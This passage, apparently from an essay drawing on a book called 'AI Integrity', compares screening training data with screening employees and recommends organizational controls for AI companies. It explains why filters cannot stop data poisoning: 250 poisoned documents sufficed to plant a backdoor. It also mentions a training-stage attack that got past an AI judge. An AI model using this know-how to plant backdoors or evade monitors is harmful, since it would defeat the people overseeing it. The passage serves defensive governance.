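Filtering training data involves the same arithmetic as screening employees. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned documents, an attacker could succeed by planting a thousand times as many, which would still be only about 0.0003 percent of a training run of 100 trillion tokens. A stricter filter would throw away more good text, just as a stricter loyalty screen flags more loyal people. *AI Integrity* also describes an attack on the later stages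 of training that got past an AI judge that had full details of how the attack worked.

A company can't rely only on inspecting a model after training, so it still needs trustworthy people in a few jobs, above all those who manage permissions, keep the logs and give the second approval. It should check these people most thoroughly and recheck them as their circumstances change. Controls can't protect ideas people carry in their heads, so the company also needs rules on outside income and conflicts of interest for staff who know the most valuable methods.

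Controls have drawbacks that will tempt companies to skip them. Waiting for a second approval slows research. Dividing work so that most staff see only part of it makes spying harder, but *AI Integrity* points out that it also concentrates knowledge of the whole system in a few people, who then become more dangerous.

The executive remains the hardest person to constrain. If he can dismiss the person who gives the second approval, or order the security team to make an exception, the rule constrains only his subordinates. To constrain him too, the company would have to assign responsibility for that approval to someone he doesn't control, such as an outside auditor who reports to independent directors, and keep a copy of the logs where he can't reach it.
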